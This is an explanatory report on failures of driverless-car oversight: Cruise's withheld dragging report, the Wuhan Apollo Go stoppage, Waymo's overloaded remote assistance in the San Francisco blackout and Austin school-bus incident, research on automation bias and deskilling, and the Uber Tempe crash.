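Cruise also omitted the dragging from the one-day and ten-day written reports that NHTSA required. It first reported the dragging in an update on 3 November, according to NHTSA's consent order. The DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, and then recalled 950 cars to install software that it said would have kept the car stationary.

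Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and Cruise cancelled its expansion plans and laid off 24% of its employees. The company offered $75,000 to settle the Public Utilities Commission's complaint that it had withheld information. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer oversight.

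Cruise also admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. By contrast, the law firm Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

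Investigators had no driver to question about the second movement because nobody was in the car. Cruise held the recordings that showed the movement most clearly, so regulators relied heavily on the company to point it out.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, ran its largest fully driverless operation in Wuhan, covering about 3,000 square kilometres. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of its cars there stopped in the road and would not move.

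In a brief account quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Wuhan's traffic police said that their preliminary finding was a system failure, that passengers had got out safely and that nobody was hurt. On 2 April a city transport official promised to publish the results of an investigation.

Press accounts of other details differ somewhat. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives a reported total of at least 100 stopped cars, some on elevated roads. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가* cites Chinese media reports of dozens of stopped cars, some passengers who spent a long time inside, and rear-end collisions. Collisions without injuries would be consistent with the police statement.

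Passengers had very different experiences of calling for help. One told the Chinese outlet Red Star News, as quoted by FintecDaily, that an on-screen message told him to stay in the car with his seat belt fastened and said staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes, nobody had come. He pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, and left the car after the agent said he could. Another passenger's emergency calls kept cutting off, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). He called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, and rescue staff were still slow to arrive. Staying inside may be sensible on a quiet street, but on an elevated road a passenger has to choose between sitting in a stationary car and stepping out into traffic, a danger that a driver could have assessed on the spot.

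The cause is still uncertain. 凤凰网科技 reports a failure of the cloud system, the remote computers the cars connect to, while the agent who spoke to the first passenger blamed a network fault. FintecDaily wrote on 5 September that Baidu had not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars had lost the ability to drive or could still drive but had instructions to stop.

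Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. Service resumed in early August, about four months later, in three districts that are away from the busiest central roads.

The consequences also reached Baidu's competitors. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) describes a freeze on Chinese robotaxi permits linked to the outage and reports that another developer, Momenta, had since obtained a licence to test in Shenzhen. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on 23 July that authorisations had resumed after several months. Both are press accounts, not official notices.

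Whatever the technical cause of the Wuhan outage, mass stoppages had happened before. A line of Cruise cars blocked streets in San Francisco in August 2023, and Waymo's cars stopped during the city's blackout three months before the Wuhan outage.

### Where stopping is dangerous

The danger from a stopped car depends partly on the speed of the traffic behind it. Suppose a following driver takes two to three seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 7 metres per second every second. At 30 km/h, the driver needs 22 to 30 metres to stop. At 80 km/h, the driver needs 80 to 102 metres, which may be further than they can see around a bend or past a lorry. An elevated road may also lack a shoulder for the car and a pavement for its passengers.

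The danger also depends on how long the car stays there, and cars stay longer when many stop at once. Suppose a company has ten road crews, each of which takes 20 minutes to reach and move a car. A single stranded car blocks its lane for 20 minutes. If 100 cars stop together, the crews have to make ten rounds, and the average car waits 110 minutes. With 100 times as many cars, the total time they block lanes is 550 times as long. Real crews would take longer still, because they would have to drive through the resulting traffic jams.

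Engineers reply that stopping is still usually better than continuing blind. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily suggested that the Wuhan cars had probably stopped because of a safety self-check, and called this a deliberate strategy to keep people safe. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, and if it cannot see, it may hit whatever is in its path at full speed. Other drivers can usually see a stationary car with its hazard lights on and steer around it. Stopping also needs little more than working brakes, whereas pulling over depends on sensors, maps and correct predictions. The Cruise crash supports the case for stopping in place, since the pedestrian would not have been dragged if the car had stayed where it first stopped.

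The argument is much weaker for a car that has lost only its connection. If its cameras and onboard software still work, it may be able to leave a fast lane and park at the next safe place, as Cruise's cars were meant to do in the third degraded state. Stopping in the lane was a poor rule if the Wuhan cars could have done this, but it may have been the best option left if the failure had disabled the driving software itself.

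Preventing one of these accidents can make the other more likely. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move quickly after a collision partly because people had criticised them for blocking traffic. A rule that cars must always stay put would have prevented the dragging but would leave more cars in live lanes. Waiting for a remote worker's approval would help with a single crash, but not when the connection has failed or a hundred cars need it at once.

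A car's own sensors also cannot detect that the rest of the fleet has stopped. Control room staff may know, but they cannot send the cars new instructions if the connection has failed. Engineers therefore have to decide beforehand what a disconnected car should do, assuming that every other car may be disconnected too. One reasonable rule would be for the car to stay still after any collision until somebody has checked around and under it, but otherwise to leave the traffic lane if its sensors and driving software still work.

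## Remote staff and simultaneous requests for help

A company that relies on remote assistance can employ far fewer people than it has cars, because most cars need no help at any given moment. This system fails if too many cars request help at once, as they did during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025. A remote worker can also give a single car a wrong answer, as happened in Austin three weeks later.

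### From request to answer

McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, described the company's process in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey:

1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed.
2. A dispatch system assigns the request to a free agent with the right certification. Some requests only ask whether the cabin is clean, while others ask for a path around an obstacle.
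3. The message crosses the network. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for agents abroad.
4. The agent reviews the situation and answers the question or suggests a path.
5. The software follows the advice, delays acting on it or rejects it. In one recorded case, a car held off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

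On average, the exchange takes "a matter of seconds". The agent then returns to a general pool and takes the next request from any car. Agents do not watch the cars between requests, so they never learn of a problem that the software fails to notice. According to McNamara, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies.

### How many requests a team can answer

The basic measure of whether a team can keep up is its utilisation:

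utilisation = arrival rate ÷ capacity

The arrival rate is the number of requests per minute. Capacity is the number of requests the team can answer per minute, found by multiplying the number of staff by the number of requests each can answer in that time. If the arrival rate is below capacity, the team keeps up on average, although some requests may wait when several arrive together. If it is above capacity, unanswered requests accumulate. For example, if 150 requests arrive each minute and the team answers 140, the queue grows by ten a minute, or 600 an hour.

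In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The company does not publish how often cars send requests for help or how long agents spend on each one, so the other numbers in this example are illustrative.

If a request takes 30 seconds, each agent can answer two a minute and the team can answer 140. If all 3,000 cars are driving and each asks once an hour, 50 requests arrive per minute. Utilisation is 50 ÷ 140, or 36%. Only about 25 agents are busy at any moment, so a manager might reasonably conclude that the team is too large.

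Now suppose a blackout affects 1,000 of the cars, and each of them needs help after every 5 minutes of driving. The arrival rate rises to 1000/5 + 2000/60, or 233 requests a minute, and utilisation rises to 1.67. The queue grows, but not forever, because a car sends no further requests while it is stopped waiting for an answer.

Let W be the time in minutes from request to answer. An affected car sends one request every 5 + W minutes, and any other car sends one every 60 + W minutes. The queue stops growing when the arrival rate has fallen to the team's capacity:

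1000/(5 + W) + 2000/(60 + W) = 140

The solution is a wait of about 4.2 minutes. Affected cars therefore spend 4.2 of every 9.2 minutes waiting, and about 455 of the 1,000 are halted at any moment. About 130 of the other 2,000 cars are also halted because their requests join the same queue, even though some of these cars may be in cities with no blackout. Requests initially rose less than fivefold, but the number of halted cars has risen from about 25 to nearly 600.

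The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Time from request to answer | Affected cars halted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 minutes | 455 |
| 77 agents on duty instead of 70 | 3.2 minutes | 390 |
| Each request takes an agent one minute | 17.6 minutes | 780 |
| Affected cars ask after every 10 minutes of driving | Just over 30 seconds | 50 |

Halving the rate at which the affected cars request help almost eliminates the queue, because agents can then handle requests faster than they arrive. Hiring 10% more agents helps much less, because requests still arrive faster than agents can handle them. To prevent the queue by staffing alone, the company would need roughly 110 agents on duty, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

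A whole fleet is rarely on the road at once, so the example is too pessimistic about how many vehicles could need help. It is also too optimistic about how many agents could respond, since not every agent is certified for every kind of request.

Planners who staff for average demand can miss the risk of simultaneous requests. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. Goodall assumed that each car would need five minutes of help every 397 hours, a rate taken from Waymo's California operations in 2018. Vehicles in the country run for about 101 billion hours a year, so on average about 11.5 million are on the road at once. If 1% of them needed help in the same five minutes, there would be about six vehicles for every operator, including those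 off shift.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, 2019) models requests that arrive in large batches. The mathematics is similar to that of a reservoir, which fills suddenly in a storm and then drains steadily. The model gives the probability that requests will exceed the team's capacity, which a company can use to work out how many agents it needs to keep that probability acceptably low. The company still has to estimate how large the batches might be, which is hard to do before a large one has occurred.

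### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday afternoon and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes the software sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The car then waits until an agent answers, Waymo (2026) said in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission.

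The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars begin to encounter dark traffic lights |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because some of its own facilities have lost power |
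| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed their usual volume |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, but a disabled Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of the crews |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher who called Waymo about that car is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
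| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each, for a total of at least 53 hours. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of traffic.

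The cars added to the work of emergency services that were already busy. The city's 911 operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line. According to the city, they were on hold for most of that time. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

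Waymo later told city officials that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed answers on the hotline. This was a common-cause failure, since the event that stranded the cars also delayed the people trying to report them.

Waymo cars also blocked buses and trams. The SFMTA identified seven cases, one of which lasted 41 minutes. It found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency thinks its records miss many incidents because staff put their normal duties first, but it acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

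Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly. Cars still had to get through dark junctions to leave the area, and each crossing could prompt another request.

### Why the cars kept waiting

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment". It said the checks had worked in smaller outages and that it was now changing them to suit its current scale. A rule that is sensible for a small fleet can therefore become dangerous as the fleet grows, even if the cars stay the same. Doubling the number of cars doubles the requests in a blackout, but the extra cars cause no delay until requests arrive faster than staff can handle them.

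Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo could have suspended the service sooner, but the design also contributed, because the cars waited for an answer however long it took.

According to McNamara's letter, a Waymo car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. In the blackout, many cars were connected but got no answer, so a car might have caused less obstruction if it had lost its connection. With a time limit, the car would treat a long wait for an answer as a lost connection. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, describes such a rule for Aurora's driverless trucks. If nobody answers, for whatever reason, the truck makes a safe maneuver such as pulling off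 the freeway.

Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car which simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at SAE level 3 rather than level 4. Smith also noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. If one car is blocking nine behind it, agents who help the nine first cannot get them moving. Sorting requests poorly could therefore cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. Smith was speculating, before Waymo had explained the backlog, but Waymo has since introduced a triage system for operational problems.

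Waymo also now alerts staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, which could shorten the delay between a surge and a suspension, which was 55 minutes in this case. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there take the outage into account and send fewer requests. In the illustrative example, sending fewer requests was by far the most effective change.

The second change relies more on the car's own judgement. If all 7,000 crossings were safe and independent, the rule of three puts the rate of unsafe crossings below about one in 2,300. But agents had confirmed some of those crossings, so the figure describes the cars and agents together. The change also applies only to blackouts, and an earthquake could produce just as many requests about blocked roads, damaged bridges and people in the street.

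### Whether Waymo could have expected it

Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge". The SFMTA answered that power cuts, communications failures and earthquakes will happen, whether or not companies call them novel. The failure fairly easily meets the criteria for foreseeability. Smith and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that accounted for overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. Smaller outages had shown that dark traffic lights trigger requests for help. A hazard analysis would also have covered what a car does if an answer comes late.

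On 8 June 2025, during another emergency in the city, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, and got no effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Officials struggled to get the facts afterwards. At a Public Utilities Commission conference on 9 January, Waymo admitted that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo treated the number of stoppages as confidential, then disclosed it voluntarily three weeks later. The city still lacked the times and locations of individual stops, which it wanted in order to plan evacuation routes and emergency access.

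Waymo apologised at a hearing before a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March. Its representatives agreed with officials that companies rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) found many other incidents in which first responders had to contact remote staff or switch off the self-driving system themselves.

According to the SFCTA's summary of the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars it has per remote operator, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. Two weeks earlier, the company had published its worldwide figures of 70 agents and 3,000 cars. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*), so the fleet had grown by roughly a third since February.

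Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety issue requiring new rules. The city asked for mandatory emergency plans, tested in joint exercises and scaled to the size of each fleet.

### What companies told Senator Markey

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) is based on replies from seven companies that develop driverless vehicles. None would disclose how often remote staff intervene, but most gave figures for network delay. The table below shows these figures and the location of the companies' remote staff.

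| Company | One-way network delay | Location of remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms to the vehicle | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US staff), 250 ms (overseas staff) | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
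| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | United States |

Markey sees the missing intervention rates as a sign that the vehicles may be less autonomous than companies claim. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of performance because its cars resolve most of them unaided. It added that the rate per mile has fallen and called the number a trade secret. May Mobility argued that companies measure interventions differently, so comparing their figures could mislead people. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but these percentages don't measure how often remote interactions occur.

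May Mobility's objection is partly reasonable, because a request that the car cancels after two seconds is very different from a ten-minute rescue. But without knowing how often requests arrive, nobody outside a company can calculate its staff's utilisation or tell how large a surge they could handle. A regulator could avoid the comparison problem by asking each company for its longest waits and its utilisation in the busiest hour.

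Zoox most clearly described how it avoids overload. It tracks how busy its staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. This should work well when demand rises gradually. In a sudden emergency, cars already on the road would keep sending requests for help while the company took them out of service.

Markey's report treats network delay as a major risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no study or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. The companies reply that their vehicles avoid collisions without waiting for a person. This argument is strong when the person only gives advice, especially if the car has already stopped. The 4.2-minute wait in the illustrative example is about a thousand times as long as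 Waymo's overseas delay, so a shortage of agents can delay help far more than their distance from the car does.

Network delay matters more when remote staff drive the vehicle themselves. Tesla allows this as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training.

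The dispute over licences mainly concerns Waymo. About half its agents work in the Philippines and must hold a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Markey argues that passing a foreign driving test is no substitute for passing an American one. Waymo responds that these agents have clean driving records, learn local American road rules and do not handle the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions. Neither side gives error rates for the two groups of agents, which would be the most direct evidence.

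All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Markey's (2026) main evidence against this assurance is an incident in Austin, Texas. He accepts that remote assistants may be an important safeguard, but asked NHTSA to investigate how companies use them.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

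The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four before the Waymo car and one after it, and there were no crashes.

The agent's location matters because Markey's report raises the possibility that the agent lacked an American licence or saw outdated information over a slow connection. The agent answered from Michigan, so Waymo's overseas staffing cannot explain the answer. A delay of a fraction of a second is also unlikely to explain it, since the lights were flashing before the car sent its request and the stop arms were still out when the car left. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent gave that answer.

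The incident also shows a limit to the car's ability to reject bad advice. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and its software can refuse. But the Waymo car requested help with something its software could not determine with confidence, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. The car had correctly stopped, and the human check led it to commit a violation.

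Even very accurate agents will sometimes make such mistakes. At the illustrative rate of 50 requests a minute, a team handles 72,000 a day. If agents get one in 10,000 wrong, they make about seven mistakes a day. Most would do no harm, but the consequences depend heavily on the question. Wrongly telling a car that a school bus has its signals on makes it wait briefly, while wrongly telling it that the signals are off may send it past children crossing the road.

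A company could therefore require a second agent to agree before a car passes a school bus. That would catch many errors, but two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake. The extra check would also take staff time, though not much if it applied only to school buses. Waymo judges its agents partly on how quickly they handle requests. Faster answers shorten the queue but leave agents less time to look carefully.

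Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on while the bus still had its lights on or its stop arm out. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025, two months before the Austin incident. Updating the driving software may do little to prevent the same violation when a remote agent's answer causes it.

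NHTSA's inquiry, opened in November 2026, will examine the update and the causes of the continuing violations (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). It is not yet clear how many of the violations involved remote staff. The NTSB is also investigating the other Austin incidents, including one on 25 March (Talk1370, 2026, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

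## The person left to watch

A remote assistant joins only after a car signals for help. Many organisations instead keep a person beside the machine, or in front of its display, to watch it continuously and step in when it goes wrong. This can be safer than relying on the machine to report its own mistakes, but people tend to be worse at watching a machine do a task than at doing the task themselves.

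### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the problem, concerns conventional automation in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge writes that designers see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and is often the hardest part of the job.

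Two of these tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed changes, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. An operator who has only watched for years may have become a novice again. If the plant then responds oddly, they can't easily tell whether it is faulty or they have misjudged the controls. Taking over also calls for more skill than usual, because something is already wrong.

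Bainbridge calls monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task". The computer may decide faster than a person and weigh more information, so the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If managers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is also unclear when the person should overrule it.

Some obvious remedies don't work well. Operators required to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Adding artificial failures to keep people alert teaches them to distrust the system. Bainbridge prefers to let operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or to give them practice on a simulator. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating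 for a fault can hide it until nobody can recover. Only a reliable automatic response can handle a failure that develops within seconds.

Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators step in so rarely that they get almost no practice. An organisation that cuts training because the machine works well may be cutting it where operators need it most.

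The paper is an argument built on earlier studies, and it combines several effects that later researchers have measured separately. A person may stop noticing problems, trust the machine too much, lose track of what is happening or forget how to do the job. These distinctions matter because a safeguard that helps with one effect may do nothing for another.

### Vigilance and automation bias

Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare signals. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded from such work that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for much longer than half an hour when very little happens. This is somewhat too strong, since people in these experiments still catch many of the signals, but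 in safety-critical work the ones they miss may lead to serious harm.

In 2013, Google let employees commute in self-driving cars on condition that they watched the road. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept. Google ended the trial within weeks and decided to develop cars that needed no human driver.

Automation bias can affect even people who are wide awake. They may follow a machine's bad advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. A closely related habit, automation complacency, is checking a reliable machine too little. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how it can build up as each good result encourages people to rely on a system a little more, while severe failures may be too rare to correct this growing reliance.

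Recent experiments with AI show that training and explanations are at best partial remedies. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and could consult a chatbot's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. These doctors averaged about 73%, compared with 85% for the others, whose suggestions were all correct. The gap combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice, but it does show that the doctors did not reliably filter out the errors.

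*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Somebody reviewing an AI system's work therefore needs something to check it against other than the system's own fluent explanation.

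### Awareness and skill

Situation awareness is a person's current picture of what the system is doing and what will probably happen next. It takes time to build, and Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A road is simpler than a chemical plant, but a driver who has been reading has only seconds to form a picture of it. Remote assistants have the same difficulty with every request. Staying alert is not enough if the display leaves out what matters, and a person who understands the problem well can still lack the skill to deal with it.

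The most discussed recent evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after.

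| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the AI caused the fall, the doctors were missing adenomas they would previously have found in about one of every 17 patients. The 19 doctors were experienced, so the fall was not due to beginners failing to learn.

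The study cannot show that AI was the cause, because doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without it. The centres also did 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Trials have generally found that this kind of AI helps doctors find more adenomas, yet the last row of the table shows that these doctors found slightly fewer with AI than they had alone in the first period. That difference could easily be chance, but it could also mean that the patients had changed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have started to search less carefully, which would be easier to reverse.

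A small randomised experiment gives firmer evidence about people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), had 52 software developers complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library and then take a quiz without help. Those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had not. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill they would need to supervise an AI system's code. Bainbridge had a similar worry in 1983. Most people watching automated plants at the time had learned by running them manually, and she doubted that the next generation would have the same skills.

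### Does better automation make failures worse?

If all four effects grow as machines take over more of a task, more automation should improve routine performance but make failures harder to handle. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. With more automation, people and machines together did better at routine work, and people's workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, however, people who had been using more of it coped worse and were less aware of the situation. This harm seemed most likely once a system went from analysing information to choosing what to do. For example, a pilot warned that a plane is too low still has to decide how to respond, but if the system also selects the response, the pilot only has to approve it.

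Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Its critics doubt it applies to professionals. Most of the evidence comes from simplified laboratory tasks, while real operators have years of training, colleagues and written procedures. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) put licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator, varied how much of the work was automated, and did not find the predicted trade-off.

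Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the hypothesis. They objected to the choice of automation, pointed out that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, and suspected that it had too few participants to detect the effect. They also noted that the operators' own ratings gave the hypothesis some support. Neither side has settled the matter. Well-trained crews may well cope better than people in a laboratory, but an organisation that has cut the training and the crew cannot rely on that.

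Even if the effect is real, more automation can still be safer, because the rate of uncaught failures is the machine's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures its operator misses. To use invented numbers, suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 hours and its operator misses 10% of the failures. One failure gets through every 10,000 hours. If a new version fails a quarter as often but its bored operator misses half of the failures, one gets through every 8,000 hours, which is slightly worse. If the new version fails a tenth as often and the operator still misses half, one gets through every 20,000 hours, which is twice as good as the original. A company therefore cannot assess a supervised system by testing the machine alone.

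### Tempe: from two operators to one

In March 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a trained operator sat at the wheel. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was developing the car, a modified Volvo. The most complete account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Until the autumn of 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried two operators. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and note unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, with a tablet for recording events. The company told the NTSB that the tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more cars on the road. Wired reported that some employees heard the real aim was to spread labour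 costs over more miles. Uber denies that cost was a factor. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said that a single operator would normally test only more mature software. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise was still using two operators.

The person with the laptop had not watched the road full-time, so the change did not halve the attention on it. But the remaining operator now had to look away to use the tablet, and nobody else in the car would see them pick up a phone. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Managers showed him video of himself still typing after the car moved off, which he did not remember doing, and Uber fired him.

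Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It fired nine and retrained the others. The real number was probably higher, because managers rarely watched the recordings from the driver-facing cameras, and usually only after somebody had reported a colleague.

### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road, four lanes wide at that point, away from any crosswalk. The Uber car was approaching at about 44 miles per hour with the self-driving system in control.

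| Seconds before impact | What the system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified it as unknown and assumed it was stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified it as a bicycle, then predicted that it would continue along the next lane | Looking down |
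| 1.5 | Reclassified it as unknown and planned to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Turned the wheel at 39 miles per hour |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object and never predicted that she would cross the road. It also had no rule for predicting that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they regularly met jaywalkers. The company used motorised dummies to train operators to handle them.

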